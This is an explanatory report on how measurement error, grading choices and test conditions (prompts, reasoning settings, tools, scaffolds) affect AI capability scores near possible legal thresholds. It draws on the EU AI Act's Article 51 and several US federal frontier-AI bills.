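# Measurement error and grading judgment near a legal threshold for general AI capability

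## What is a composite capability score, and how could it trigger legal duties?

A composite capability score is a single number that summarizes how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model does across several tests. Its designers choose which tests or abilities to include, give each a fixed weight, and add up the weighted results, much as a school combines exam marks into a final grade.

A statute could attach legal duties to a composite capability score. It might provide, for example, that once a model scores 80 out of 100, its developer must pay for an outside audit or wait for government approval before release. The fixed score at which the duty begins is the threshold, or bright line, and the legal rule that attaches the consequence is the trigger. Lawmakers who worry about what AI models can do would like to regulate them on that basis, but the usual measure today is the amount of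 computation used in training, which is only a proxy for capability.

No known law in force uses a composite score this way, though European Union law already contains a capability test that could include one. Any such score would have some measurement error. This usually hardly matters, because models scoring 79 and 81 are about equally capable, but if legal duties began at 80, only the second model would trigger them.

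### How a composite is built

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) built a composite score for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people use loosely for AI with the full range of a human mind. They count a system as AGI if it at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental skills and its proficiency at them. They based their measure on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory that sorts human mental abilities into broad families with narrower skills beneath them. The theory grew out of a century of statistical work on mental tests.

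They derived ten broad abilities from it and gave each a weight of 10%. The total runs from 0% to 100%, and 100% means AGI. This is a higher standard than a college degree because it represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list. The scheme leaves out physical skills, and its example questions are all in English. The paper scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), as follows.

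| Ability (10 points each) | Some of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging text, sounds, images | 2 | 4 |
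| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick, simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into sub-scores. There are 47 in all, nearly all worth between one and four points. The largest, at six points, is retrieval fluency, which is how easily a model produces ideas (one task is to list as many uses of a pencil as possible). GPT-5, for example, scored seven points for reasoning. It got both points for deduction, two of the four for induction, both for working out what other people believe, and the single point for planning. It got none for adaptation, which means inferring an unstated sorting rule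 from feedback on right and wrong guesses.

Human graders can award the points by hand, and the published points are all whole numbers, so the total changes by at least one point at a time. One point is for pointer fluency, the speed and accuracy with which a model moves a mouse. The sample task is to draw as many circles as possible in twenty seconds. If a law set its threshold at 80 on this scale, a model scoring 79 could become subject to legal duties by gaining that one point.

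The two totals date from October 2025 and don't show how models on sale in December 2026 would score. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only these two scores in August 2026. This section uses them to illustrate the arithmetic.

Hendrycks and colleagues provide the total score for convenience but warn that it "could be misleading", because a simple sum can hide a failure in one ability on which much else depends. In their example, a model scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. A model with nine points in each of the ten abilities would also total 90%. The two models would have very different capabilities, but a threshold at 90% would treat them alike. The paper recommends reporting the scores for all ten abilities alongside the total.

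That advice is good for researchers but awkward for legislators, because a profile has ten numbers and a bright-line rule needs one. A statute could set a minimum for each ability as well as for the total, which would deal with the amnesia case, but each minimum would be another threshold with its own measurement error.

The weights are also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues describe equal weighting as one of many possible configurations, which they picked to reward breadth. If a legislator decided that memory storage should count double, GPT-5 would still have 57 points, but out of 110, and its score would drop to about 52%. If reading and writing counted double instead, it would have 67 points out of 110, or about 61%. Neither figure contains a mistake, and both describe the same model, so they differ only because the weights differ.

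### What error does near a threshold

Metrologists call the exact quantity they want to measure the measurand, and a statute that relies on a capability score needs to define it. GPT-5's 57% is the score for its "Auto" mode, which lets the system decide how long to reason. In "thinking" mode, the same model often takes a long time to answer, which would help on hard problems and hurt on the speed tests, so "GPT-5's score" could mean at least two different quantities.

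Search tools raise a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues regard looking facts up online as a workaround that masks a weak memory, but a regulator concerned with what a model can do in the world might well want the search tool switched on. A score could also measure either performance on one fixed set of questions or ability in the whole field they come from. The paper aims to measure the broader ability, and usually treats success on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. A law that specified only "a score of 80" would leave all of this open, and two honest testers could then report different numbers without either having made an error.

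Even after the law defines what a score must measure, two kinds of error remain. One is random error, which varies from one measurement to the next. Language models usually generate text partly by chance, so a model may get a question right on one run and wrong on another. These errors partly cancel when testers run the test many times and average the results. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a score, in points.

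Systematic error pushes every measurement in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. Scores will be consistently too low if the tester gives the model poor instructions, and too high if the developer trained the model on the test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions to guard against the effect of such training.

Suppose the threshold is 80, the standard error is 2 points, and readings scatter around the true score in a bell curve, with no systematic error for now. A model scores 81. The uncertainty band, the range of true scores reasonably consistent with the reading, conventionally extends about two standard errors to either side, so here it runs from 77 to 85. This band straddles the threshold, so the legal question can't be settled from this reading, because an 81 fits a true score of 78 exactly as well as it fits one of 84.

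If legal duties depend only on a model's measured score, the law can produce a false trigger, which imposes duties on a model whose true score is below the threshold, or a missed trigger, which imposes none on a model whose true score is at or above it. How often each happens depends on how close the model's true score is to the threshold.

| True score | Chance of a reading of 80 or more | Chance of the wrong legal result |
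|---|---|---|
| 76 | 2% | 2% (false trigger) |
| 79 | 31% | 31% (false trigger) |
| 80 | 50% | 50% (missed trigger) |
| 81 | 69% | 31% (missed trigger) |
| 84 | 98% | 2% (missed trigger) |

Measurement error rarely changes the outcome for a model four points from the threshold, but a model one point away is misclassified nearly a third of the time. Averaging four independent runs halves the standard error to 1 point and reduces the chance of a false trigger for the model at 79 from 31% to 16%. With sixteen runs, that chance falls to about 2%.

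Suppose that the testers' instructions are poor and lower every model's score by 3 points. A model with a true score of 82 should trigger the duties, but its measured scores cluster around 79. A single run puts it below the threshold 69% of the time. Averaging four runs raises that to 84%, and averaging sixteen raises it to 98%, so extra testing makes the wrong result more likely. An uncertainty band that reflects only random error would also narrow as runs were added, but it would be centered near 79 rather than 82.

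### The legal position in December 2026

The closest provision in force to a capability trigger is Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which defines a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" that has its own legal duties. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the wording as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 1(a), a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which must be evaluated with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". Benchmarks are standard tests used to compare models.

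As written, this binding law depends on measured capability, but the article specifies no benchmark, weights or pass mark. Its only number is in paragraph 2, which presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. A developer can contest that presumption, but it serves as the working threshold. Under paragraph 1(b), the Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision, using a broader set of criteria.

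The European Commission's page on the AI Act's preamble, *Recital 111*, defines a model as having high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models. Each stronger model raises this standard, so a fixed score of 80 would not match it for long. A legislator could instead set the threshold at the leading model's score, but then both the leader's and the newcomer's scores would carry error. If each has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of about 2.8 points.

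Recital 111 also treats training computation as only one of several "relevant approximations" for capability, and calls for benchmarks to supplement it. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, which are secondary rules adopted under powers in the main law. A composite score could apparently enter EU law this way, without a new statute. Under the recital, however, any benchmark should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

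Computation was a reasonable first choice for a legal threshold. A developer can estimate it from the hardware and running time before the model is finished, and two engineers' estimates should be close. A capability score requires a finished or nearly finished model and people competent to test it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the need for competent testers in discussing a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed for the United States. The framework's pre-release check would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every major release.

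The argument against a computation threshold is that it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. When developers find better training methods, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a threshold that covered the right models one year may miss equally capable ones the next.

The US Congress has not passed a law of this kind, but California, New York and Illinois have. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as organised around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

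The FRONTIER Act has the clearest definition of what it covers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. This threshold is ten times the EU figure. An older bill, which would have set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy, also set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

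Under the July text, which developers carry the heavier duties depends on their revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

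The July text would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the computation threshold but not lower it. Cheaper hardware is the reason to raise it. The official would have to take better algorithms into account, but they are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let a smaller training run produce an equally dangerous model.

Later provisions of the July text do address capability testing. A large developer would have to set its own risk thresholds and assess whether each of its frontier models has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. Independent verifiers seeking a licence would have to submit the benchmarks and metrics they plan to use. Test scores would thus matter a great deal to a developer the law already covers, but they would not help determine whether it is covered. Representative Lori Trahan has since proposed a revised bill,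 which may differ on these points.

The other two proposals are newer, and their details are less clear. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a release that Targeted News Service carried, and aimed it at the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would require approval before release, but do not report which models would need a licence. The definition of a covered model would matter even more in such a regime than in the FRONTIER Act, because wrongly classifying a model as covered could keep a product off the market.

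The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Their 19 November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises safety requirements for "frontier artificial intelligence" but gives no numerical threshold. So it is unclear whether either of these two proposals would use computation, a capability score or something else to decide which models it covers.

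Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE draft would allow CAISI to hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which would be hard to do without some scale of capability. Growth is the difference between two scores, so the same arithmetic applies as for the moving EU standard. If a model gains 5 points between two tests, each with an independent standard error of 2, the band around that gain runs from roughly −1 to 11 points. A systematic error that stayed the same in both tests would cancel out, but the random error would remain, and on those figures a regulator could not rule out zero growth.

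## How much does a score change when the same test is run again?

The examples above assumed a standard error of 2 points, which is realistic. When researchers give a model the same test again under the same conditions, its score typically moves by a point or two, and occasionally by more than five. Rerunning a test shows only part of the random error, because a different but equally fair set of questions would have produced a somewhat different score. Whether a regulator should count that extra error depends on what the score is legally meant to measure.

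### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower settings favor the likeliest tokens. At 0, it always takes the likeliest token, which is called greedy decoding.

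Greedy decoding doesn't give the same answer every time in practice, though in principle it should, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

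*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains how this affects a model on a busy server. The server handles requests in batches, and the order of the additions depends on the shape of the batch. A request that shares a batch with others can therefore get very slightly different probabilities than it would alone. Usually this makes no difference, but it can swap the two most likely tokens when they are almost tied.

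*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The outputs differed between combinations, but the underlying variation almost vanished when the chips stored each number in 32 bits rather than 16. A regulator that runs the model itself could use 32 bits. But if it tests a model through a company's online service, the company chooses the hardware and the batches.

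Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the score itself. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested the coding model DeepSWE-preview at two temperatures. With the same basic software around it, the model solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0. A law that required a temperature of 0 to make results repeatable would have lowered this model's score by 11 points and still failed to make them repeatable, because the runs at 0 varied about as much as the other runs.

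Small differences matter most in agent tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps and each step depends on the ones before. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B, at a temperature of 0, had to add a feature to Django, a widely used web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the wording of the model's reasoning differed slightly, and the runs began with different searches. In one, the model looked in a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. Across the study, runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the transcript.

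A model's score on a single long task can change a lot from one run to the next. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports three runs of an expense-reimbursement task. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, and a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

### How far repeated scores spread

Many of these swings cancel out over a whole test. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix reported problems in real software. They paired each model with two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and ran each pairing ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

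The standard deviation between runs, which is the standard error of a single run's score, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a developer who could choose which run to report could shift the reported score by several points.

*AgentLens* (2026) found a similar spread on another set of agent tasks. Over five runs, the model GLM-5.1 had a mean score of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Most of the variation came from whether the model finished the task. Of 32 test points, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

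The variation was larger for some of the eight agents in *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing programs. Over three rounds, the agents' standard deviations ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points, though three rounds give only a rough idea of the spread. The top agent, Hy4-Preview, scored 34.6, 32.7 and 40.2, so it would have crossed a legal threshold of 35 in only one round. It came first in every round, and the other agents' ranks changed little. Stable ranks help a buyer choose between models, but a regulator applying a fixed threshold needs the scores to be stable.

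Averaging repeated runs reduces the error in a score, but detecting small differences takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two agents, at the conventional 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a two-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. By the same arithmetic, distinguishing a model's score from a fixed threshold one point away takes about 18 runs, because the threshold has no measurement error.

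A law could also use the number of tasks a model solves at least once, or every time, instead of its average score. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 107 tasks in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The model solved 47 tasks at least once but only 14 all three times. The 47 may matter more for a law about dangerous abilities, since one success in three attempts could be enough to do harm. If a law is about whether AI can reliably replace workers, the 14 would matter more.

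### A worked example with 200 questions

Suppose a test has 200 questions. A model always solves 80 of them, never solves 40, and solves each of the other 80 half the time. Its expected score is 80 + 40 = 120 out of 200, or 60%.

If the model solves a question with probability p, the variance of one answer is p(1 − p). This is zero for the 120 questions whose outcome is certain and 0.25 for each of the other 80, so those 80 produce all the run-to-run error. Call the average variance over the whole test W. Here W is 80 × 0.25 / 200, or 0.10. If a tester asks n questions and runs the test k times, with independent answers, then:

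Standard error on the fixed test = √(W / (n × k))

For one run this is √(0.10 / 200), or 2.2 points. For the average of three runs it is 1.3 points.

Those figures are right if the law defines the score as performance on these 200 questions. But the questions may be there to represent a wider field, such as all of chemistry. In that case the choice of questions was itself partly luck, because another 200 might have included more that the model always solves, or fewer. The size of this error depends on how much p varies from question to question. Call the variance of p between questions B. In the example, it is (80 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6² + 80 × 0.1²) / 200, or 0.14. If the questions are a random sample of the field:

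Standard error for the wider field = √(B / n + W / (n × k))

| What the score measures | One run | Average of three | Very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 200 questions | 2.2 | 1.3 | Close to 0 |
| The wider field | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The same answers can put a model below a legal threshold or leave the result uncertain, depending on whether the law is about these 200 questions or the wider field. Suppose that the average of three runs is exactly 60 and the threshold is 63. The uncertainty band for the 200 questions runs from 57.4 to 62.6, so the model is below the threshold, but the band for the wider field runs from about 54 to 66, which includes the threshold.

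The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, draws the same distinction. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". It analyzes the results of 22 models on three well-known tests. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

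Testers often use a simpler formula that needs only the score and the number of questions. Here it gives √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 points. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that this method is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. A tester can't correct the width from a single run, because one run doesn't show which questions the model would answer differently next time. To separate W from B, a tester has to ask each question at least twice.

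A statute could choose as its measurand either a model's score on a fixed test or its performance across the field from which the questions are drawn. A fixed test is easier to administer, and two laboratories should get nearly the same result if they average enough runs. But lawmakers who worry about what a model can do in the world presumably don't care about 200 particular questions. A fixed test also becomes less informative once developers have trained on its questions, so a regulator would probably need to replace them from time to time. Each new edition would be a new draw from the field, and a model could cross the threshold because the questions had changed.

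### Why more runs can't replace more questions

In the formula for the wider field, extra runs shrink only the second term. B / n stays the same, so repeating the test can never bring the standard error in the example below 2.6 points. Extra questions shrink both terms. With 600 answers, the standard error is 2.9 points if the tester asks 200 questions three times and 2.0 points if the tester asks 600 questions once.

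A tester who treats the 600 answers from three runs as answers to 600 separate questions would report a standard error of 2.0 instead of 2.9. The statistical methods for avoiding such mistakes are old, and Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adapted them to language models. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for applying these methods, cites Miller for cases in which the correct standard error was more than three times the one testers usually report.

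The best balance of runs and questions depends on the test. NIST's summary compares two groups of questions on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One group consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently from run to run, but their performance varied more from question to question. Adding runs would therefore reduce measurement error more in the logic score than in the table score, and adding questions would do the reverse.

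Repeating a test more times can reduce the uncertainty in its score. The Endpoint Accuracy Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, checks whether companies that host a model deliver the accuracy the model reaches on Artificial Analysis' own machines. One of the index's three tests has only 25 questions, each about a very long text. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) raised the number of repeats from 10 to 25, and the average 95% interval on that test narrowed from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points. A corrected answer key and a new automatic grader may have helped too.

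These intervals come from variation between repeats, which is suitable for comparing hosts. Every host runs the same model on the same 25 questions, so luck in the choice of questions largely cancels out. That luck still matters when a law compares a score with a fixed number. If a model solved 60% of the 25 questions, and those questions were taken to represent all work with long texts, the standard error could be as high as 10 percentage points, no matter how many times the tester repeated them.

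The standard error is larger when questions are related. Suppose the 200 questions come in 40 groups of five, each about one passage of text. A model that misreads a passage may get all five questions wrong, so the five answers carry less information than answers to five unrelated questions. Statisticians account for this by multiplying the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1) × r), where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between answers within it. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the single-run standard error for the wider field rises from 3.5 to 6.0 points. With a correlation of 1, it rises to 7.7 points, and the test is only as precise as one with 40 unrelated questions.

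Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of office work whose 91 tasks belong to only four business scenarios and share source files within each. A model that happens to suit one scenario could do well on a large part of the test.

Run-to-run error on a fixed test can also be larger if the answers within a group of tasks succeed or fail together. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two runs of a model called M2.7 on 980 web-development tasks at a temperature of 0. The outcome changed between pass and fail on 113 tasks (11.5%). If those changes had been independent and equally likely in either direction, they would typically have shifted the total score by only about one percentage point. But the tasks belonged to 50 projects, and some of the changes were concentrated in the same project. In one project, the model scored 30% on one run and 0% on the other.

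### The error bars that testers publish

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the best-known measures of AI ability reported with an interval, the "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A legal threshold of eight hours, a normal working day, would fall well within that interval.

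METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping: it draws many random samples from its tasks, recalculates the horizon for each sample and measures how much the results vary. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In March 2026 METR listed this as a major source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. It had only about 230 tasks to cover work lasting from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took longer than 30 hours.

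When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the changes were probably not due to sampling luck alone. Whatever the cause, a developer near a legal threshold could have gained or lost duties without changing its model.

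Testers use different error bars. Epoch AI, a research group, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and shows one standard error on either side of the average. METR uses a 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side. Epoch gives 0.55 ± 0.03 for one set of 16 runs, which would be roughly 0.49 to 0.61 on METR's convention. If a statute required "an uncertainty interval" without saying which kind, a tester could report one standard error instead of a 95% interval and make the range about half as wide.

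NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, open for comment until 31 March 2026, proposes practices for voluntary use. According to the trade outlet Executive Gov, the draft recommends that testers report confidence intervals or standard errors. That would be a good start, but a legal trigger would also need to specify the quantity being measured, the number of runs and the confidence level.

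The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests with fixed weights into a single score, is perhaps the current composite closest to what a legislator might use. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 57. GPT-6.2 Astra had gained five points on its predecessor, which puts it at about 62. Neighboring models in this group are therefore one to three points apart. Because the published scores are whole numbers, a gap of one could be anything from almost zero to almost two.

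One of the nine tests is enough to show how little a one-point gap means. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each three times. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 59% of them. If the tasks are independent, the run-to-run standard error of that figure is at most 3.4 points. As an estimate of performance on scientific work in general, the figure has a standard error of 3.4 to 5.9 points, depending on how consistent the model is on each task. The test makes up 15% of the total, so it alone gives the total a standard error of up to 0.5 points for these 70 tasks, or 0.5 to 0.9 points for scientific work in general. The other eight tests can add further error.

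The one-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 could thus easily be chance, and a threshold between them would be hard to defend on these scores. The three-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to explain by chance. The composite Endpoint Accuracy Index has an average 95% interval of ±4.3 points. That figure doesn't apply to the Intelligence Index, which uses different tests and a different scale, but it shows that a composite of three tests can remain uncertain by several points even after 25 repeats of one of them.

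Repeating the Intelligence Index often enough to resolve such gaps would be expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 averages 44 minutes per task and costs an average of $26.54 per task, and every task is already run three times in three of the agent tests.

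## How much depends on prompts, tools and testing effort?

Changing the test conditions can change the same model's score by 10 or 20 points, and sometimes by far more, while repeating a test under the same conditions usually changes it by a point or two. The tester decides how to word the questions, how long the model may reason, which tools it gets, how many attempts count and how much work to put into the set-up. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. When elicitation is inadequate, the score is too low every time, so the error is mostly systematic.

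### Wording and answer format

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray spaces, irrelevant personas and paraphrases to the questions of well-known tests without changing the right answers. For each kind of change, they recorded how much accuracy fell under the most damaging version. Averaged over six multiple-choice tests, typos and other word-level changes lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5% and that of GPT-5 by 9.3%. Paraphrases lowered it by 0.4% and 5.7%, respectively. GPT-5 was on its "minimal" reasoning setting, so it would probably do better in normal use. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the loss may be due to chance.

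A regulator's questions are unlikely to contain typos, but their wording can still affect a model's score. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight fairly small open models about 20 rewordings of each problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems as published. It solved only 38.2% of them in all the wordings, and 99.2% in at least one. In one problem, it correctly added up the thickness of four books, but when the researchers expanded the question into a string of smaller ones, it replied that it didn't have enough information.

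The 38% and 99% figures for Phi-4 take the worst or best of many wordings for each problem separately, so no tester would report either as the model's score. But they show that rewording can help as well as hurt. Strong models lost more correct answers than they gained, partly because a model that already gets 93% right has few wrong answers to recover. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites earlier studies in which paraphrases changed individual answers while overall accuracy stayed stable.

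Scores also depend on the required answer format. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) varied only the instructions for presenting the answer to each task. The effect ranged from near zero to large enough to dominate the average score. A model can lose the mark for a correct answer in the wrong format. This happened at METR in February 2026, when its scoring code rejected some correct answers that contained spaces or line breaks. Staff found the fault by reading transcripts of surprising failures, and rescored the runs.

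### Reasoning time and repeated attempts

Many companies let users set how much a model reasons before it answers. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, gave eight models the same questions at several of these settings. GPT-5.6-luna scored 64.0% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, with reasoning off and 90.0% at the highest setting they tried. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.6-terra went from 7.3% to 97.0%. Most of that gain came from turning reasoning on, since the lowest reasoning setting already gave 89.7%.

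Hendrycks and colleagues measured GPT-5's published AGI score of 57% in "Auto" mode. If OpenAI changed how Auto mode decides when to reason, the same model could get a different score. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) varied GPT-5's reasoning setting on a test of mental imagery, and the model's average score rose from 2.04 at "minimal" to 3.35 at "high". That increase can't be converted into points on the AGI scale.

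More reasoning doesn't always raise a model's score. *CaveBench* (2026) compared low and high reasoning settings on 200 questions about physical apparatus. Sol's score rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while a Gemini model's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. A law that required the highest setting for every model would therefore have tested Sol near its best but the Gemini model near its worst.

Testers also limit how many tokens a model may use on each task and how many answers it may submit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, studied these limits in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models much larger token budgets than usual on five tests, let them resubmit answers, and ran every task five times with feedback on whether an answer was right and five times without. They also worked out what would happen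 if testers split the same total budget among ten independent attempts and counted a task as solved when any attempt succeeded.

| Test | Gain from a larger token budget | Gain from resubmitting answers | Gain from splitting the budget ten ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
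| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

These are average gains in points, and they overlap, so they can't be added together. The first column measures gains over the token budget that testers typically use. For Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers raised that budget from 64,000 tokens to five million. Testers already allow up to about 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, which may be why nearly doubling the budget did so little. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

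McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct, so the gains from repeated attempts need careful interpretation. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it didn't. Someone who asks a hard question usually has no answer key and couldn't pick out the one good answer among several bad ones, but someone writing software can often run the program to see whether it works. The number of attempts a legal test should count depends on which of these situations the law is about.

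### Tools and scaffolds

Changing the scaffold can also change scores substantially, though the evidence is less consistent. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks that need web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The other two added a separate planning step, and one of them also had the model review its own progress. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points, while GPT-5.5's differed by only 6.

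The 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a software defect. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain some of the gap. And even if all three scaffolds were equally good, their best and worst scores would usually differ, because each score contains some luck.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects published comparisons, including one in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another. According to the paper, different teams built these scaffolds with different budgets, so it is hard to tell which parts caused the gap. Small studies can also exaggerate the effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a 27-point range for GPT-4o across four scaffolds, but it used only 15 tasks, so the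 range amounts to a difference of four tasks.

METR (2026) found that specialized scaffolds made almost no difference in a comparison that should have favored them. It measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, and with METR's simple loop. Claude Code scored higher in 50.7% of the resampled results, about what chance would give. Quadrupling its token budget barely changed the result. GPT-5 did no better with OpenAI's Codex than with METR's scaffold. METR suggests that companies designed these tools for work in which a person checks in, while its own tests run without one.

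A scaffold can affect the number of tokens a test uses more than it affects the score. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. Under a tight token limit, a difference like that could easily change the score, so a law that fixed the limit but not the scaffold would still allow much of the variation in scores.

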